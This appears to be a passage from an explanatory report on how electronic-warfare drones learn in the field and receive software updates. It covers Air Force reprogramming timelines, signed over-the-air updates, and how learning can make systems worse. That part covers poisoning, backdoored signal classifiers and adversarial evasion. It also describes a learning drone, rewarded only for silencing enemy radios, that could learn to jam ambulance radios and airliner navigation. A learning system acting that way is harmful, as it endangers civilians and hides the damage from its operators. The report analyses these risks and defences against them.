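Simulations also tend to leave out the difficulty of changing channel. The ground station in the example listens on all five channels, but a cheaper station might listen on only one. The drone would then have to send it a message about each change over the link that the jammer is attacking. If that message got lost, the drone and the station would be on different channels, and the drone would record a failure on a channel that was working.

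Engineers can reduce the gap between simulation and flight by varying the simulated terrain, delays and jamming, so that the drone does not learn the quirks of one simulator. They can then connect real radios by cable, which adds real timing and hardware faults without disturbing other users of the spectrum. They also need flight tests, because a cable cannot reproduce the effect of an antenna turning away as the drone banks. Ideally, they repeat the same jamming on two flights, one with learning on and one with it off. Without that comparison, an improvement on the second flight might come from better weather or a slightly different route.

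### Passing a lesson to another drone

A drone can share what it has learned using far less data than the recordings it learned from. For channel choice, it needs to send only the number of tries and the number of replies for each channel. At two bytes per number, five channels take 20 bytes, plus a few more for the place and time.

In federated learning, each drone retrains its own copy of a model and sends the new weights, while its recordings stay on board. A computer then averages the weights, giving more influence to drones that trained on more examples. If one drone sets a weight to 0.8 after 300 examples and another sets it to 0.4 after 100, the average is 0.7.

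Sending even a compact model over a drone's command link can take too long during a mission. Krayani and colleagues put the link's maximum data rate at 100 kilobits per second. At that rate, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's 6.6-megabyte signal classifier would take almost nine minutes to send. If the drones retrained and shared only a last layer of 2,000 weights, sending it would take less than a second.

What one drone learns may also be wrong for another that receives it. Channel 2 might fail in one valley because of a jammer and work well beyond the next ridge. Local transmitters, terrain and the receiver can all affect how well a channel works. Heublein and colleagues' classifiers had a similar problem when tested outside the area where they were trained.

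A drone that receives another drone's results can use them as a starting point but give them less weight than its own. Suppose one drone reports that only 10 of its 40 messages on channel 2 got a reply. A second drone, on the other side of a ridge, then gets 9 replies to its first 10 messages on that channel. If the second drone gives the first drone's results full weight, it will calculate a success rate of 19 in 50, or 38%, and may abandon a good channel. If it counts those 40 messages as only four, with one reply, it will calculate 10 in 14, or 71%.

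How much a drone should discount a report depends on what the report describes. A report that channel 2 is blocked may no longer be true a minute later or a kilometre away. But a report that a jammer returns to the last channel it detected in use could help wherever the same type of jammer appears, until its operators change that rule. A drone could therefore give more weight to reports about a jammer's behaviour than to reports about particular channels, provided it can confirm that the reports came from a friendly drone.

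## How are updates written and delivered to systems in the field?

People still write most of the updates that reach electronic warfare equipment. The US Air Force is the best documented case. Most aircraft in its published tests have crews, but a drone with a mission data file would need much the same work on the ground.

### From a changed radar to a new file

Suppose a radar that has been in the library for years starts sending its pulses at a different rate, and aircraft stop recognising it. The Department of the Air Force divides the response into four stages:

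1. Detection. Computer models compare newly collected signals with the stored descriptions and flag the differences. A crew can also start the process by reporting that their equipment missed something. Intelligence analysts then judge whether the radar has really changed, but the engineers do not have to wait for their answer.
2. Analysis. Engineers work out what the change does to each electronic warfare system. It may defeat one receiver and make no difference to another. They also suggest tactics for crews to use in the meantime.
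3. Reprogramming. Engineers rewrite the mission data file and test it in a laboratory, then in flight if necessary.
4. Delivery. The reprogramming centre puts the file on a classified network. A higher headquarters authorises units to use it, the local commander decides whether to load it, and maintenance staff install it.

The engineers also need data on friendly and civilian transmitters, because without it an entry broad enough to match every version of the enemy radar might also match the radar at a nearby airport.

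The deadline for an update depends on its priority. In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the file within 24 hours of analysts confirming the change. For an urgent update, the goal is to get the file to flying units within 72 hours. For a routine update, a March 2026 supplement for the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea allows up to 120 days from the announcement of the change to the last aircraft being ready.

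Emergency files also go out before anyone has tested whether they work with the equipment that ground crews use to load and inspect them. The rules do not exempt these files from the laboratory test of the change itself.

### What the three-hour clock measures

The Air Force used to update its B-52 bombers and F-15 fighters every quarter, which was good enough during the Cold War. In 2021 it set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida, partly to speed up updates. That year, experts told Vedula and colleagues that even a high-priority file for one known threat took weeks or months. Changes to the program that reads the file typically took nearly two years.

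In September 2023, Colonel Josh Koslov, then the wing's commander, announced a much more ambitious goal of collecting threat information from the battlefield, reprogramming the equipment and having the update working at the front within three hours. He called this a "moonshot", according to Demarest (2023) in *Spectrum Warfare Wing’s Koslov eyes fast retooling for ‘wicked threats’*.

Nine months later, he said the wing had nearly reached its goal. It had held an exercise called Rapid Raven, and update times for more than half of its 70-odd systems were close to or under three hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes him as crediting the improvement mostly to better tactics and procedures.

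This is good progress, but the claim is less precise than the headline. Koslov did not say how many systems took under three hours and how many only came close, and the wing published no times for individual systems. The threats in the exercise were also simulated.

It is also unclear whether the time measured in the exercise included loading the file onto an aircraft. Koslov said that some systems can receive updates remotely and others need someone to plug in a device (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). If one technician spends 20 minutes on each of 40 jets, loading the file takes more than 13 hours.

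The reported time depends just as much on when measurement starts. Suppose an aircraft records a new signal on Monday, analysts confirm on Thursday that a radar has changed, and the centre releases a file on Friday. Counting from Thursday, the centre has met its 24-hour goal, but the crews have waited four days. The experts' estimate of weeks or months included intelligence work, so part of the apparent fall to three hours may come from measuring less of the process.

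### Colonel Fenner's search for better tools

Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over the wing in July 2024, said three hours was not fast enough. He refused to set a new number because people who met it would think they had done enough. DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming, Air Force spectrum warfare commander* (2024) also reports that he was surprised by how fast the wing could work in "crisis mode" compared with its normal annual cycle.

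In December 2024, he went to an electronic warfare trade show to look for software that could automate part of the work. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had seen promising tools but was "not sold yet". Above all, he wanted one that could pick out new or abnormal signals from the recordings that reach the reprogramming centres. Ideally, a later tool would do this on the aircraft and send the results ahead, so that engineers could start work before it lands. He could only recommend a tool, because his wing doesn't buy equipment.

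A tool like that would help, but it would speed up only part of the work. If an update takes ten hours and engineers spend four of them sorting data, a tool that sorts instantly still leaves six hours of work. Vedula and colleagues found so many manual steps that speeding up one would mostly lengthen the queue for the next. For example, test computers were scarce and slow, so a team that wrote files faster would have more of them waiting to be tested.

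By September 2025, the wing had halved the time it took to reprogram waveforms in some cases, Fenner told Breaking Defense (*As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, 2025). Waveforms here are signals designed to disrupt an opponent's equipment, so the whole process of updating a mission data file did not necessarily take half as long. Fenner described pushing his staff to move aggressively, and the interview does not mention any new tool or a change in his opinion of existing ones.

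Less public information is available for 2026. The head of Air Combat Command watched staff validate and verify mission data files during a visit in March, but the military news release about it, *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing* (DVIDS, 2026), gives no timings. A photograph in *350th Spectrum Warfare Group change of command* (Canales, 2026) shows that Fenner was still in command in June.

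The slow process continues alongside the fast one. Lancaster, writing for the wing, describes an annual meeting that plans the next year's mission data files for bombers. Different aircraft need different files, and in 2025 the wing gained a squadron to support the files for command, surveillance and rescue aircraft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The evidence supports only the claim that the wing can update some systems within hours when it treats the matter as a crisis.

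### How much testing can engineers skip?

The wing's 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron has tried a faster wartime procedure called Agile Integrated Reprogramming. Its central component is the Mission Data Risk Matrix, which the squadron uses to judge the risk of releasing a file after a shortened review and to explain that risk to commanders. A second component sends the finished file over secure commercial and government links. Aronson reports in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* that the squadron tested parts of the procedure at exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1.

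Aronson explains what the matrix is for, but not which tests it allows engineers to shorten or what level of risk is acceptable. Risk matrices generally compare how likely a problem is with how much harm it would do. The Air Force would also need to consider the harm from waiting, since crews fly with the old file until the new one arrives.

Suppose full testing would take two more days, during which aircraft will make 200 flights. With the old file, a new radar would lead to the loss of 2% of the flights, or four aircraft. A new file would prevent all these losses if it worked, but without full testing it has a 10% chance of a serious fault, which would lead to the loss of 5% of the flights, or ten aircraft.

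Releasing the file early therefore means losing one aircraft on average (10% of ten), compared with four if the commander waits. The commander should release it while the engineers finish testing. But if the radar is rare and would bring down only 0.2% of flights, waiting would lose 0.4 aircraft on average and is the better choice.

Nobody knows these percentages in advance. Engineers may have a fair idea of how often files written in a hurry contain mistakes, but they mostly have to guess how dangerous a newly discovered radar is.

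### A new file for an F-16 in flight

In 2021, the Air Force sent a mission data file to an F-16 fighter while it was flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Staff at a software laboratory in Utah, about 375 miles from the base, transmitted the file over the jet's existing satellite link. The file was for the AN/ALQ-213, which controls the jet's warning receivers, jammers and decoys. Engineers had modified the software for a cockpit display, but the jet needed no new hardware.

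According to TWZ's *Electronic Warfare System On Air Force F-16 Gets Capability Update In Flight*, the Air Force said the test showed that a pilot could correctly identify a previously unknown threat in near real time. The test squadron's commander believed no fighter had gained a new capability in flight before.

This is the clearest public example of an over-the-air update (level 2), although the aircraft had a pilot.

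The Air Force did not say how long the file took to write, or whether engineers wrote it before the jet took off. If they did, the test showed only that they could deliver a file quickly. There is also no indication that anyone tried to jam the satellite link. The Air Force called the test a proof of concept and a first step.

### Angry Kitten's overnight updates

Angry Kitten is a jamming pod that an aircraft carries under its wing or body. Its developers built it to imitate enemy jammers in training, and it performed so well that Air Combat Command had four pods converted for use against real threats.

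In April 2022, a team tested the converted pod on F-16s for two weeks at China Lake in California. Each day, the jets flew against several kinds of threat on the test range. Each night, programmers at Nellis rewrote the mission data file to correct weaknesses they had seen, and the team tested the new version in the next day's flights. The team completed 30 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which funded the trial.

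The programmers could work this fast because they wrote the pod's jamming techniques in a special description language, separate from most of its other software. The government also owned the software, so they did not need a contractor to change it. According to a US Navy release quoted in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates* (Trevithick, 2026), such changes take days instead of months.

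The overnight work also depended on months of evaluation of the techniques by several organisations, and a laboratory in Georgia had checked the original files. The threats had known signals. The laboratory says the new versions improved the jamming but gives no measurements. The trial shows that people can refine a good file overnight, which is easier than writing one for a radar they have never seen.

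The team also had the advantage of working on a test range, where its own side ran the threats and could say whether the jamming had worked, which an enemy radar crew would not do. Later tests on the C-130, a transport aircraft, relied on this feedback even more. Engineers on board used it to change the jamming techniques during the flight, with the people controlling the range reporting the results (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* (2026)).

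In 2026, testers worked on sending updates to the pod by satellite on the HC-130J rescue aircraft. Their test centre says this cuts a process of several days to "near-real-time between sorties". Trevithick reports that the link seems to be unique to the HC-130J for now and may not fit on smaller jets. The pod has also flown on F-16s in the conflict with Iran.

Between 10 and 28 April 2023, a squadron in Nevada also tested the pod on a large drone, the MQ-9 Reaper. According to *53rd Wing tests Angry Kitten Pod on MQ-9* (Heflin, 2023), the aim was to show that the drone could carry out electronic attack. Neither that article nor *Angry Kitten EA Pod Completes Initial Integration on MQ-9A* (Scott, 2023) mentions any change to the pod's files during those tests. The overnight updates happened on a crewed fighter, so they don't show that anyone has updated a drone in the same way.

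### Would three hours be fast enough?

Vedula and colleagues concluded that the Air Force needs to respond to the most advanced threats within seconds to minutes, which is far from the other figures in the table.

| Figure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, urgent goal | Analysts confirm the change | Flying units receive the file |
| 24 hours, emergency goal | Analysts confirm the change | The centre releases the file |
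| Overnight, Angry Kitten trial | The day's flights end | The next day's flights begin |
| 3 hours, Koslov's goal | The wing collects the threat information | The update is working at the front |
| Seconds to minutes, RAND's target | The aircraft examines the signals around it | It has a suitable response |

A response within one minute would be 180 times as fast as Koslov's three-hour goal. If a reconnaissance drone can fly for only two hours, an update that takes three hours will always arrive too late to be used on the same flight.

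However, the RAND researchers call for updates this fast only against radars and air defences that can change their signals during an encounter. During a conflict, hours or days may be enough against a less capable opponent. They allow weeks to months for advanced threats that intelligence staff are studying in peacetime, and years for simple threats that change slowly.

Part of the researchers' argument is that people can also respond by sharing intelligence and coordinating by hand, which may take a few dozen minutes, so a slower update adds little against a threat that is already active. The argument is reasonable, but their times come from interviews, official doctrine and imagined scenarios, not from measurements of how often enemy radars change.

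In their view, getting the existing process down to minutes would require the aircraft to do more of the work itself, at level 3 or above, because automating individual steps would not be enough. They still see a role for the work on the ground.

### Installing an update on a drone

To update the hypothetical reconnaissance drone, engineers put the new mission data file in a package with a version number and a list of compatible drones. They then sign the package using a program that reduces its contents to a short string of characters, called a hash, and calculates a signature from the hash with a secret number, called the private key. The drone stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

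If an opponent changes a single character in the package, the signature no longer matches and the drone rejects the package. Engineers must also encrypt the package if they want to keep it secret, because the signature does not hide the contents. A file that labels a friendly radar as hostile will still pass the check if the right people signed it, because the signature does not show that the contents are correct.

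The drone needs enough memory for two copies of its software. It runs the old version from one part of memory while it writes the new version to another, then restarts with the new version. If the new version fails to start or fails a self-test, the drone goes back to the old one. Many phones install updates this way.

This kind of automatic rollback catches crashes but misses plausible errors, such as the mislabelled radar. That file would load normally, so a person would have to notice the error and order the drone to return to the earlier version.

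Rollback also creates a security problem. An opponent who recorded an old package could send it again, and its signature would still be valid. A drone that installed it would lose everything that later versions had added. Drones usually guard against this by refusing any package with a lower version number than their current one. To withdraw version 42, engineers can sign the contents of version 41 again and send them as version 43.

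Updates are safest to install on the ground with the motors off. Restarting the signal-sensing payload in flight might leave the drone unable to detect threats for 20 seconds, and restarting the flight computer could make the drone crash. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC) has published a design that isolates flight and safety software from mission systems, so that mission system updates do not affect whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

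That separation has limits on a drone that can choose its own route. If a faulty mission data file makes the drone avoid a radar that is not there, the flight software may work correctly and still steer the drone so far off course that its battery runs out.

### Releasing it to five drones first

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad update with a staged release. They send the update to a few drones first, then to a larger group if the first has no trouble, and then to the whole fleet.

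A small first group can easily miss a serious fault. Suppose a fault appears in 30% of flights, and five drones each fly once. Each flight has a 70% chance of going well, so the chance that all five do is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

About 17% of the time, the engineers would see five good flights and release the update to the whole fleet. In a fleet of 100 drones, about 30 would then have the fault on their next flight.

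If each of the five drones flew three times before the engineers decided, the chance of missing the fault would fall to about 0.5%. The extra flights might take only a day, but the other 95 drones would still have the old file that day. The Mission Data Risk Matrix is meant to inform this kind of choice between speed and testing in a war.

The calculation also assumes that each flight is an independent trial, but five drones that fly over the same field on the same afternoon will meet much the same signals. If the fault appears only when two jammers transmit at once, and there are no jammers in the area, 500 flights might not reveal it. A better first group would include different places, missions and versions of the drone, and engineers would check the mission records for wrong labels as well as crashes.

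### Jammed links, old drones and mismatched versions

An over-the-air update has to arrive when the radio link is at its worst. Suppose the package is one megabyte, divided into 1,000 blocks, and interference destroys 20% of the blocks. If the drone had to receive the whole package intact in one attempt, it would almost certainly never succeed. If it requests only the missing blocks, the sender transmits an average of 1,250 blocks. At 100 kilobits per second, that takes about 100 seconds, compared with 80 on a perfect link.

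A stronger jammer might slow the link to 5 kilobits per second. The package would then take almost 27 minutes to send, even if every block arrived. The engineers could instead send only what had changed, which might be a single 200-byte entry that takes less than a second. But the drone can apply such a change only if it has the exact version the engineers expected. If the link fails completely, the drone should keep using the old file and wait for a field update after landing.

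Older drones may not have enough memory for two copies of the software, so a failed installation can leave them with no working version. Some need a cable to receive updates, and some may lack the processing power for a newer recognition model. Engineers then have to write a smaller update for those drones or leave them with the old version. Every extra variant needs its own tests, and an opponent may learn which drones are easiest to jam.

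A drone's mission data file can also be incompatible with the program that reads it. If engineers add a field to the file to record how a signal changes over time, an old program may ignore the field or misread everything after it. To prevent this, the Air Force releases the file and the program together when both have changed. A drone can also refuse any file that does not list the drone's program version.

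Drones in a group can misread each other's reports when only some of them have the new file. Suppose the new file lists a jammer as emitter 57, a number the old file gave to a friendly radio. If an updated drone reports emitter 57 to one that has not been updated, the second drone will mistake the jammer for the friendly radio. Designers can avoid this by never reusing a number, or by having drones send their signal measurements along with the emitter number.

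### When an opponent steals the signing key

An opponent with the private key could sign a harmful package that every drone would accept as genuine. For example, the package could make the drones ignore a particular jammer, and the engineers might not notice until drones started to be lost. The opponent would still have to get the package to the drones, perhaps by posing as their operator.

Capturing a drone should not expose the private key, because the drone needs only the public one. Capture could still expose the mission data file and any key the drone uses to decrypt its updates. Designers can limit this damage by giving each drone a different decryption key.

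The private key is safest in a device that can sign packages without releasing the key and is kept off ordinary networks. Engineers can also require two signatures, made with keys that different people hold in different places, so that a thief would have to steal both keys. This slows urgent updates a little because two people have to be available to sign them at any hour.

If a signing key is stolen, the engineers have to send every drone an instruction to reject it. They can sign that instruction with a separate master key, which they keep offline and rarely use. A drone that has been in a crate for two months will not have received the instruction, and will keep accepting packages signed with the stolen key until someone updates it.

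Keys that expire after a week would reduce this risk, but the drone would need to know the date. If it gets the date from satellites, a spoofer might be able to turn back its clock and make an expired key valid again. A drone that has been out of contact for eight days could also reject an urgent file from the real engineers until it gets a new key. Ground crews therefore need a way to replace the keys by cable, using memory that an ordinary update cannot overwrite.

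## How can learning in the field make a system worse?

A genuine, correctly installed update can still make a drone perform worse if the lesson in it is wrong. A drone that learns for itself can also learn the wrong lesson, and nobody will have checked it before the drone uses it. Some wrong lessons come from faulty or incomplete data, and an opponent can plant others.

### Learning from wrong labels

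Training treats every label as correct. If a recording of a friendly radio is labeled "jammer", training adjusts the model's weights until the model classifies the recording as a jammer, and the model may then classify similar radios the same way.

In *SEI-SHIELD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify 16 radios from recordings of their Wi-Fi signals, then repeated the training with some labels changed at random. With correct labels, the network identified the radio in 99.69% of the test signals. That fell to 78.31% with 10% of the labels wrong and to 41.90% with 60% wrong.

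One defence against wrong labels first learns which signals resemble each other, without using the labels. It then compares each recording's label with those of its 20 nearest neighbours and sets the recording aside if too few agree. In three further rounds, it restores rejected recordings if their labels match the confident predictions of a classifier trained on the recordings it kept. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 95.46%, and a much simpler technique, which trains the network to be less certain of every label, did equally well. With 30% wrong, the simpler technique's accuracy was only 75.27%, compared with 91.25% with filtering.

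These label errors were random, but a drone's own errors would probably follow a pattern. If reflections from one hillside always make a friendly radio look like a jammer, all 20 neighbours may have the same wrong label, and the filter would then keep it. Zhang and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, in which a model that has learned from wrong labels helps to decide which labels are wrong. A drone that labels its own recordings has this problem from the start.

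The best defence is a label from another source, such as a second drone with a different view of the emitter or an analyst after the drone lands. Until it gets that label, the drone can save the recording as "unknown" and not train on it.

### Forgetting old threats

Suppose a drone's model can recognise 49 radar signals and is retrained only on recordings of five new ones. None of these recordings has an old label, so the model can reduce its training errors by never giving the old labels. Training may also change weights that the model needs to recognise the old signals. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

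Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested 18 ways of training a model on 54 radar signals, which it learned in ten groups of five or six. The signals were artificial, though the makers of one of the four datasets had sent theirs through real radio equipment. The table gives the final F1 scores when one classifier had to cover all 54 signals and saw each new recording once. F1 reflects both missed and mistaken identifications.

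| Training method | Final score |
|---|---|
| New signals only | 0.4% |
| New signals, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for old ones | 0.4% |
| New signals mixed with stored examples of old ones | 33.1% |
| The best method that used stored examples | 41.1% |
| All old and new recordings together | 69.8% |

Mixing in old examples is called replay. The model could store 5,120 examples, just over 1% of the training data. Together, the model and its examples took up about 35 megabytes, which a drone could probably carry. But even the best replay method scored far below a model trained on all the data. The task was also easier than a drone's, because Rabie and colleagues gave every new signal a correct label and told the system that it was new.

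Forgetting is also hard to notice. If the opponent has not used an old radar for six months, recent mission records won't show that the drone can no longer recognise it.

The safest remedy is to retrain on the ground with the full archive and test the new model on old threats before it replaces the current one. In flight, the drone could leave its model unchanged and keep a separate list of typical examples of new emitters. Rabie and colleagues describe an earlier method that works roughly this way. Keeping the model unchanged protects what it has learned, but the drone can add a new emitter only if the model already measures the features that distinguish that emitter.

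### Fitting one place or opponent too closely

A model that adapts to the conditions in one place can also get worse at recognising the same signals under other conditions. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) reports a simulation in which models learned the same four signal types in seven stages, each with a different mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's frequencies. A model that simply retrained at each stage ended with an average accuracy of 77.31%, compared with 94.54% for one with a defence against forgetting. The simply retrained model's accuracy on earlier conditions had fallen by an average of about 26 percentage points since it first learned them, compared with about 6 points for the model with the defence.

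A drone that retrained every day over one valley might therefore improve there but get worse everywhere else. Engineers who tested it only in that valley would miss the decline.

Opponents differ, just as places do. Suppose a drone has recorded 100 of a jammer's moves, and in 70 of them the jammer returned to the drone's last channel. A new crew then takes over the jammer and never does this. After 40 more moves, the drone will still estimate the chance of this happening at 50%, because 70 of the 140 moves it has counted fit the old crew's habit.

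If the drone counted only the last 20 moves, it would adjust sooner, but it would also lose what it had learned about the first crew, who may return. A better approach is to keep separate records for different places and opponents, with a general model to fall back on. Krayani's simulated drone similarly kept two models and used whichever fitted better.

### When the drone chooses its own evidence

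A drone's choices determine which results it can learn from. Suppose channel A delivers 90% of messages and channel B delivers 50%. The drone tries each channel once, then always uses the one with the better average. There is a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) that A fails on its only trial and B succeeds. A's average is then zero, and B's can never fall that low, so the drone keeps using B. Over 1,000 messages, it delivers about 400 fewer than it would have on A.

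Exp3 gives more weight to results from channels it rarely uses, to correct for having fewer of them. Liu and colleagues show that if the estimates are not right on average, the error builds up from round to round.

The correction works only if the drone sometimes tries every option. Trying a route is riskier than trying a radio channel, because a failure might mean losing the drone rather than one message. A drone that has learned from a false alarm to avoid a valley will never collect the evidence that the valley is safe. The designers could make the drone discard such warnings after a few days, or people could check the valley by other means.

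The same thing can happen with recordings if a drone is short of storage and saves only the signals its detector flags as unusual. Analysts would never receive recordings of the jammers the detector missed, and the next model would learn mostly from signals the old one could already detect. Saving a small random sample of the other signals would help, but it wouldn't recover the records of drones that never came back.

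### Planted lessons and disguised signals

Poisoning corrupts what a system learns. For example, an opponent might cause a drone to learn that a certain jammer is a harmless radio. This differs from evasion, in which the opponent leaves the model unchanged but alters the jammer's signal so that the model misclassifies it as a radio.

*Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) describes an early simulation of a contest between a learning jammer and a learning transmitter. The jammer listened for acknowledgements and learned to predict which transmissions would succeed. It cut the number of successful messages in 500 time slots from 383 to 25. The transmitter then poisoned the jammer's training data by deliberately making some wrong choices, such as staying silent when the channel was free. This raised the number to about 108.

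A simpler jammer, which transmitted whenever it measured a strong enough signal, let through only 70 messages. The transmitter's trick failed because this jammer did not learn. Learning had made the learning jammer much more effective, but after the transmitter misled it, it did worse than the simple one.

More recent research shows that an attack can leave a hidden weakness. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates an attacker who alters and relabels 5% of the signals used to train a classifier. The attacker wants the classifier to work normally until a particular distortion appears in a signal. When signals were about six times as powerful as the noise, the classifier gave those with that distortion the attacker's chosen label about 95% of the time. Several known defences failed to stop the attack.

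If a drone labels its own recordings, an opponent's misleading signal might influence both the recording and the label. An opponent cannot normally change the labels in an engineer's database by transmitting a signal.

An attacker can also tamper with the rewards a system learns from. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attack that reverses or shrinks a learning radio controller's reward whenever the controller performs well, so that it learns to treat good actions as harmful. In the paper, the attacker knows the learning algorithm. An opponent who knew less might leave one channel clear for weeks, let the drones learn to prefer it, and block it on the day of an attack.

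An opponent can also mislead a drone by withholding signals. Armed forces keep some radar and radio modes in reserve for war, so a drone that trains on peacetime signals learns only the modes its opponent was willing to show. Filtering the training data can't reveal the reserved modes, because they haven't been transmitted yet. These modes are secret, so there is little public evidence of how much difference they make.

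The best protection against poisoning is to limit how much any one encounter can change the model. Designers can require evidence from several places and times, and keep new lessons apart from the main model until an analyst has reviewed them. These measures would not reveal signals an adversary is holding in reserve, so the drone also needs a safe response to emitters it cannot identify.

An attacker can evade a trained system without access to its training data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten low-power radios of a type used for sensors and other small devices. Their neural network matched 97.6% of transmissions to the correct radio. When they added a disturbance designed to mislead the network, with a thousandth of the signal's power, accuracy fell to 5.2%. Ordinary noise of the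 same power had hardly any effect.

The attacker needed full knowledge of the network to design that disturbance. In a more realistic test, the attacker practised on different radios and a different network, and still caused the system to misidentify 81.7% of transmissions. But the researchers added the disturbance on a computer instead of transmitting it, and they made the recordings in an office with the radios two metres from the receiver. An attacker in the field would also have to cope with distance and reflections.

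One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add disturbed signals with correct labels to the training data. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a method that cleans up the signal before classifying it. An opponent may still find a disturbance that neither method handles well, so it helps to check the classification against other evidence, such as the signal's direction. If a drone learns from a signal it has misidentified, the evasion also poisons its training data.

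### Harm to friendly and civilian users

If a drone's reward depends only on silencing an enemy radio, jamming an ambulance radio on the next channel doesn't lower the reward. The drone might learn, for example, to use more power because it works better. In open space, four times the power doubles the distance at which the jamming has a given strength, which quadruples the area it covers.

The drone may have no way to detect the harm. An airliner's satellite navigation receiver does not transmit, so it gives the drone no sign when it stops working. The mission records could show a complete success even though nearby aircraft had lost satellite navigation.

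Jammers can interfere with friendly forces without any learning. For example, Ukrainian jammers that people had switched on brought down some of Jajcay's drones, and his account involves no learning system. A drone that chose its own jamming channels could make such interference harder to prevent, because even its operators might not know which channels to warn other units about.

The best defence is a list of protected frequencies and a power limit, both enforced by a part of the drone that learning cannot change. People still have to keep the list current. If an allied unit moves to a new channel at noon, a drone with that morning's list may jam that channel.

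### One flaw in a hundred drones

When drones share what they learn, they also share mistakes. Suppose each drone in a fleet of 100 has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But if the only cause of failure is a flaw they share, and whatever triggers it affects every drone at once, the chance is 1%.

| Fleet of 100 drones | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all | Average loss |
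|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 63% | Practically zero | 1 drone |
| One shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1 drone |
| Two groups of 50 with unrelated flaws | 2% | 0.01% | 1 drone |

The average loss is the same whether drones fail separately or all together, but a commander can usually carry on after losing one drone, whereas losing 100 at once could end the operation. Running a different software version on each half of the fleet makes a total loss much less likely. It also doubles the testing, and if only one version recognises a new jammer, half the fleet is unprotected. Releasing each update to a few drones first would catch some shared flaws, but not one that appears only when an opponent sends a particular signal.

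In federated learning, a computer averages the drones' weights, which could let one bad drone influence the rest. Suppose each drone counts in proportion to the number of training examples it reports, and 99 drones set a weight to 0.5 after training on 100 examples each. An opponent controls another drone, which reports a weight of 1.0 and falsely claims 9,900 examples. That drone gets as much influence as all the others together, and the average rises to 0.75.

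If the computer counted every drone equally, the average would be only 0.505. If it used the middle value instead, the weight would stay at 0.5. But if only one honest drone had met a new jammer, either method would also nearly or completely ignore its report. An analyst should therefore look at unusual reports before the computer discards them.

### Is it safer not to learn?

A system that never changes also becomes less reliable as its opponents adapt. *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, says that Russia develops and updates its electronic warfare equipment and sensors much faster because of the war in Ukraine. It argues that European countries need to improve their own capabilities, partly to keep existing systems and weapons effective.

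A fixed model also lets an opponent reuse an attack. Ma and colleagues found that a single disturbance misled their network about 84% of the time and worked about as well on recordings from later dates.

Research on jamming supports the case for adapting. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learning radios adapted quickly to changing jammers and kept a high rate of successful transmission. In the simulations in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), a detector that kept adapting after its initial training caught 86–92% of jamming from strategies it had not seen, compared with 68–76% for the benchmark detector. The detectors also differed in design, so learning in use may not explain the whole gap.

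This is a good argument for updating the drone, but people can update it too. Suppose a drone handles 90% of its encounters with emitters correctly when its software is new, and the figure falls by two percentage points a week as threats change. If it retrains itself every week, it usually gets back to 90%, but each time there is a 5% chance that it learns something harmful and handles only 40% correctly until the following week. On average, it handles 87.5% correctly.

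From the third week, a drone that never changes does worse than the self-training drone. But if engineers install a checked update every two weeks, and the updates are free of serious faults, the drone handles 90% one week and 88% the next, an average of 89%. With these figures, the drone updated by engineers does better than the self-training one. If they can update it only every four weeks, its average is 87%, and the self-training drone is slightly ahead.

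The averages also don't show that if the whole fleet shares each week's lesson, a 5% risk of a bad week means a 93% chance of at least one in a year. An opponent who planted the lesson could choose when to exploit it.

The argument for onboard learning is strongest when threats change during a flight, because an update from the ground may not arrive in time. Even then, the drone could adapt to a jammer during the flight and return to its approved software after landing, while analysts decide whether to keep what it learned. If the same jammer appeared the next day, the drone might have to learn about it again, but a false lesson would last for only one flight.

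## How can a system be tested if it keeps changing?

A test result applies to one version of a system in the conditions of the test. If version 41 of the reconnaissance drone's software recognises 98 of 100 jammers on a desert range, that is good evidence of how it will perform in the desert, but weaker evidence of how it will perform over a city full of transmitters, and weaker still of how version 42 will perform. Engineers therefore need to record with every result the versions of the program, the mission data file and the model, along with the hardware, the place and the threats.

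When engineers write the updates, they can stop changing the software while they test it. But if 100 drones each retrain on their own flights, the fleet could have 100 different untested versions by evening.

### How many trials does one version need?

Suppose a commander wants a drone that handles at least 99% of its encounters correctly. Engineers run a series of independent trials and allow no failures. A drone with a success rate of exactly 99% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row, and a worse drone has less chance than that. The engineers want this chance to be below 5%, which takes 299 trials:

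0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If all 299 succeed, that shows 99% reliability with 95% confidence. The table gives the same calculation for other targets. Its last column divides up the three hours that Colonel Koslov set as the US Air Force's goal for a whole update.

| Reliability to show | Failures allowed | Trials needed | Time for each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 0 | 299 | 36 seconds |
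| 99% | 1 | 473 | 23 seconds |
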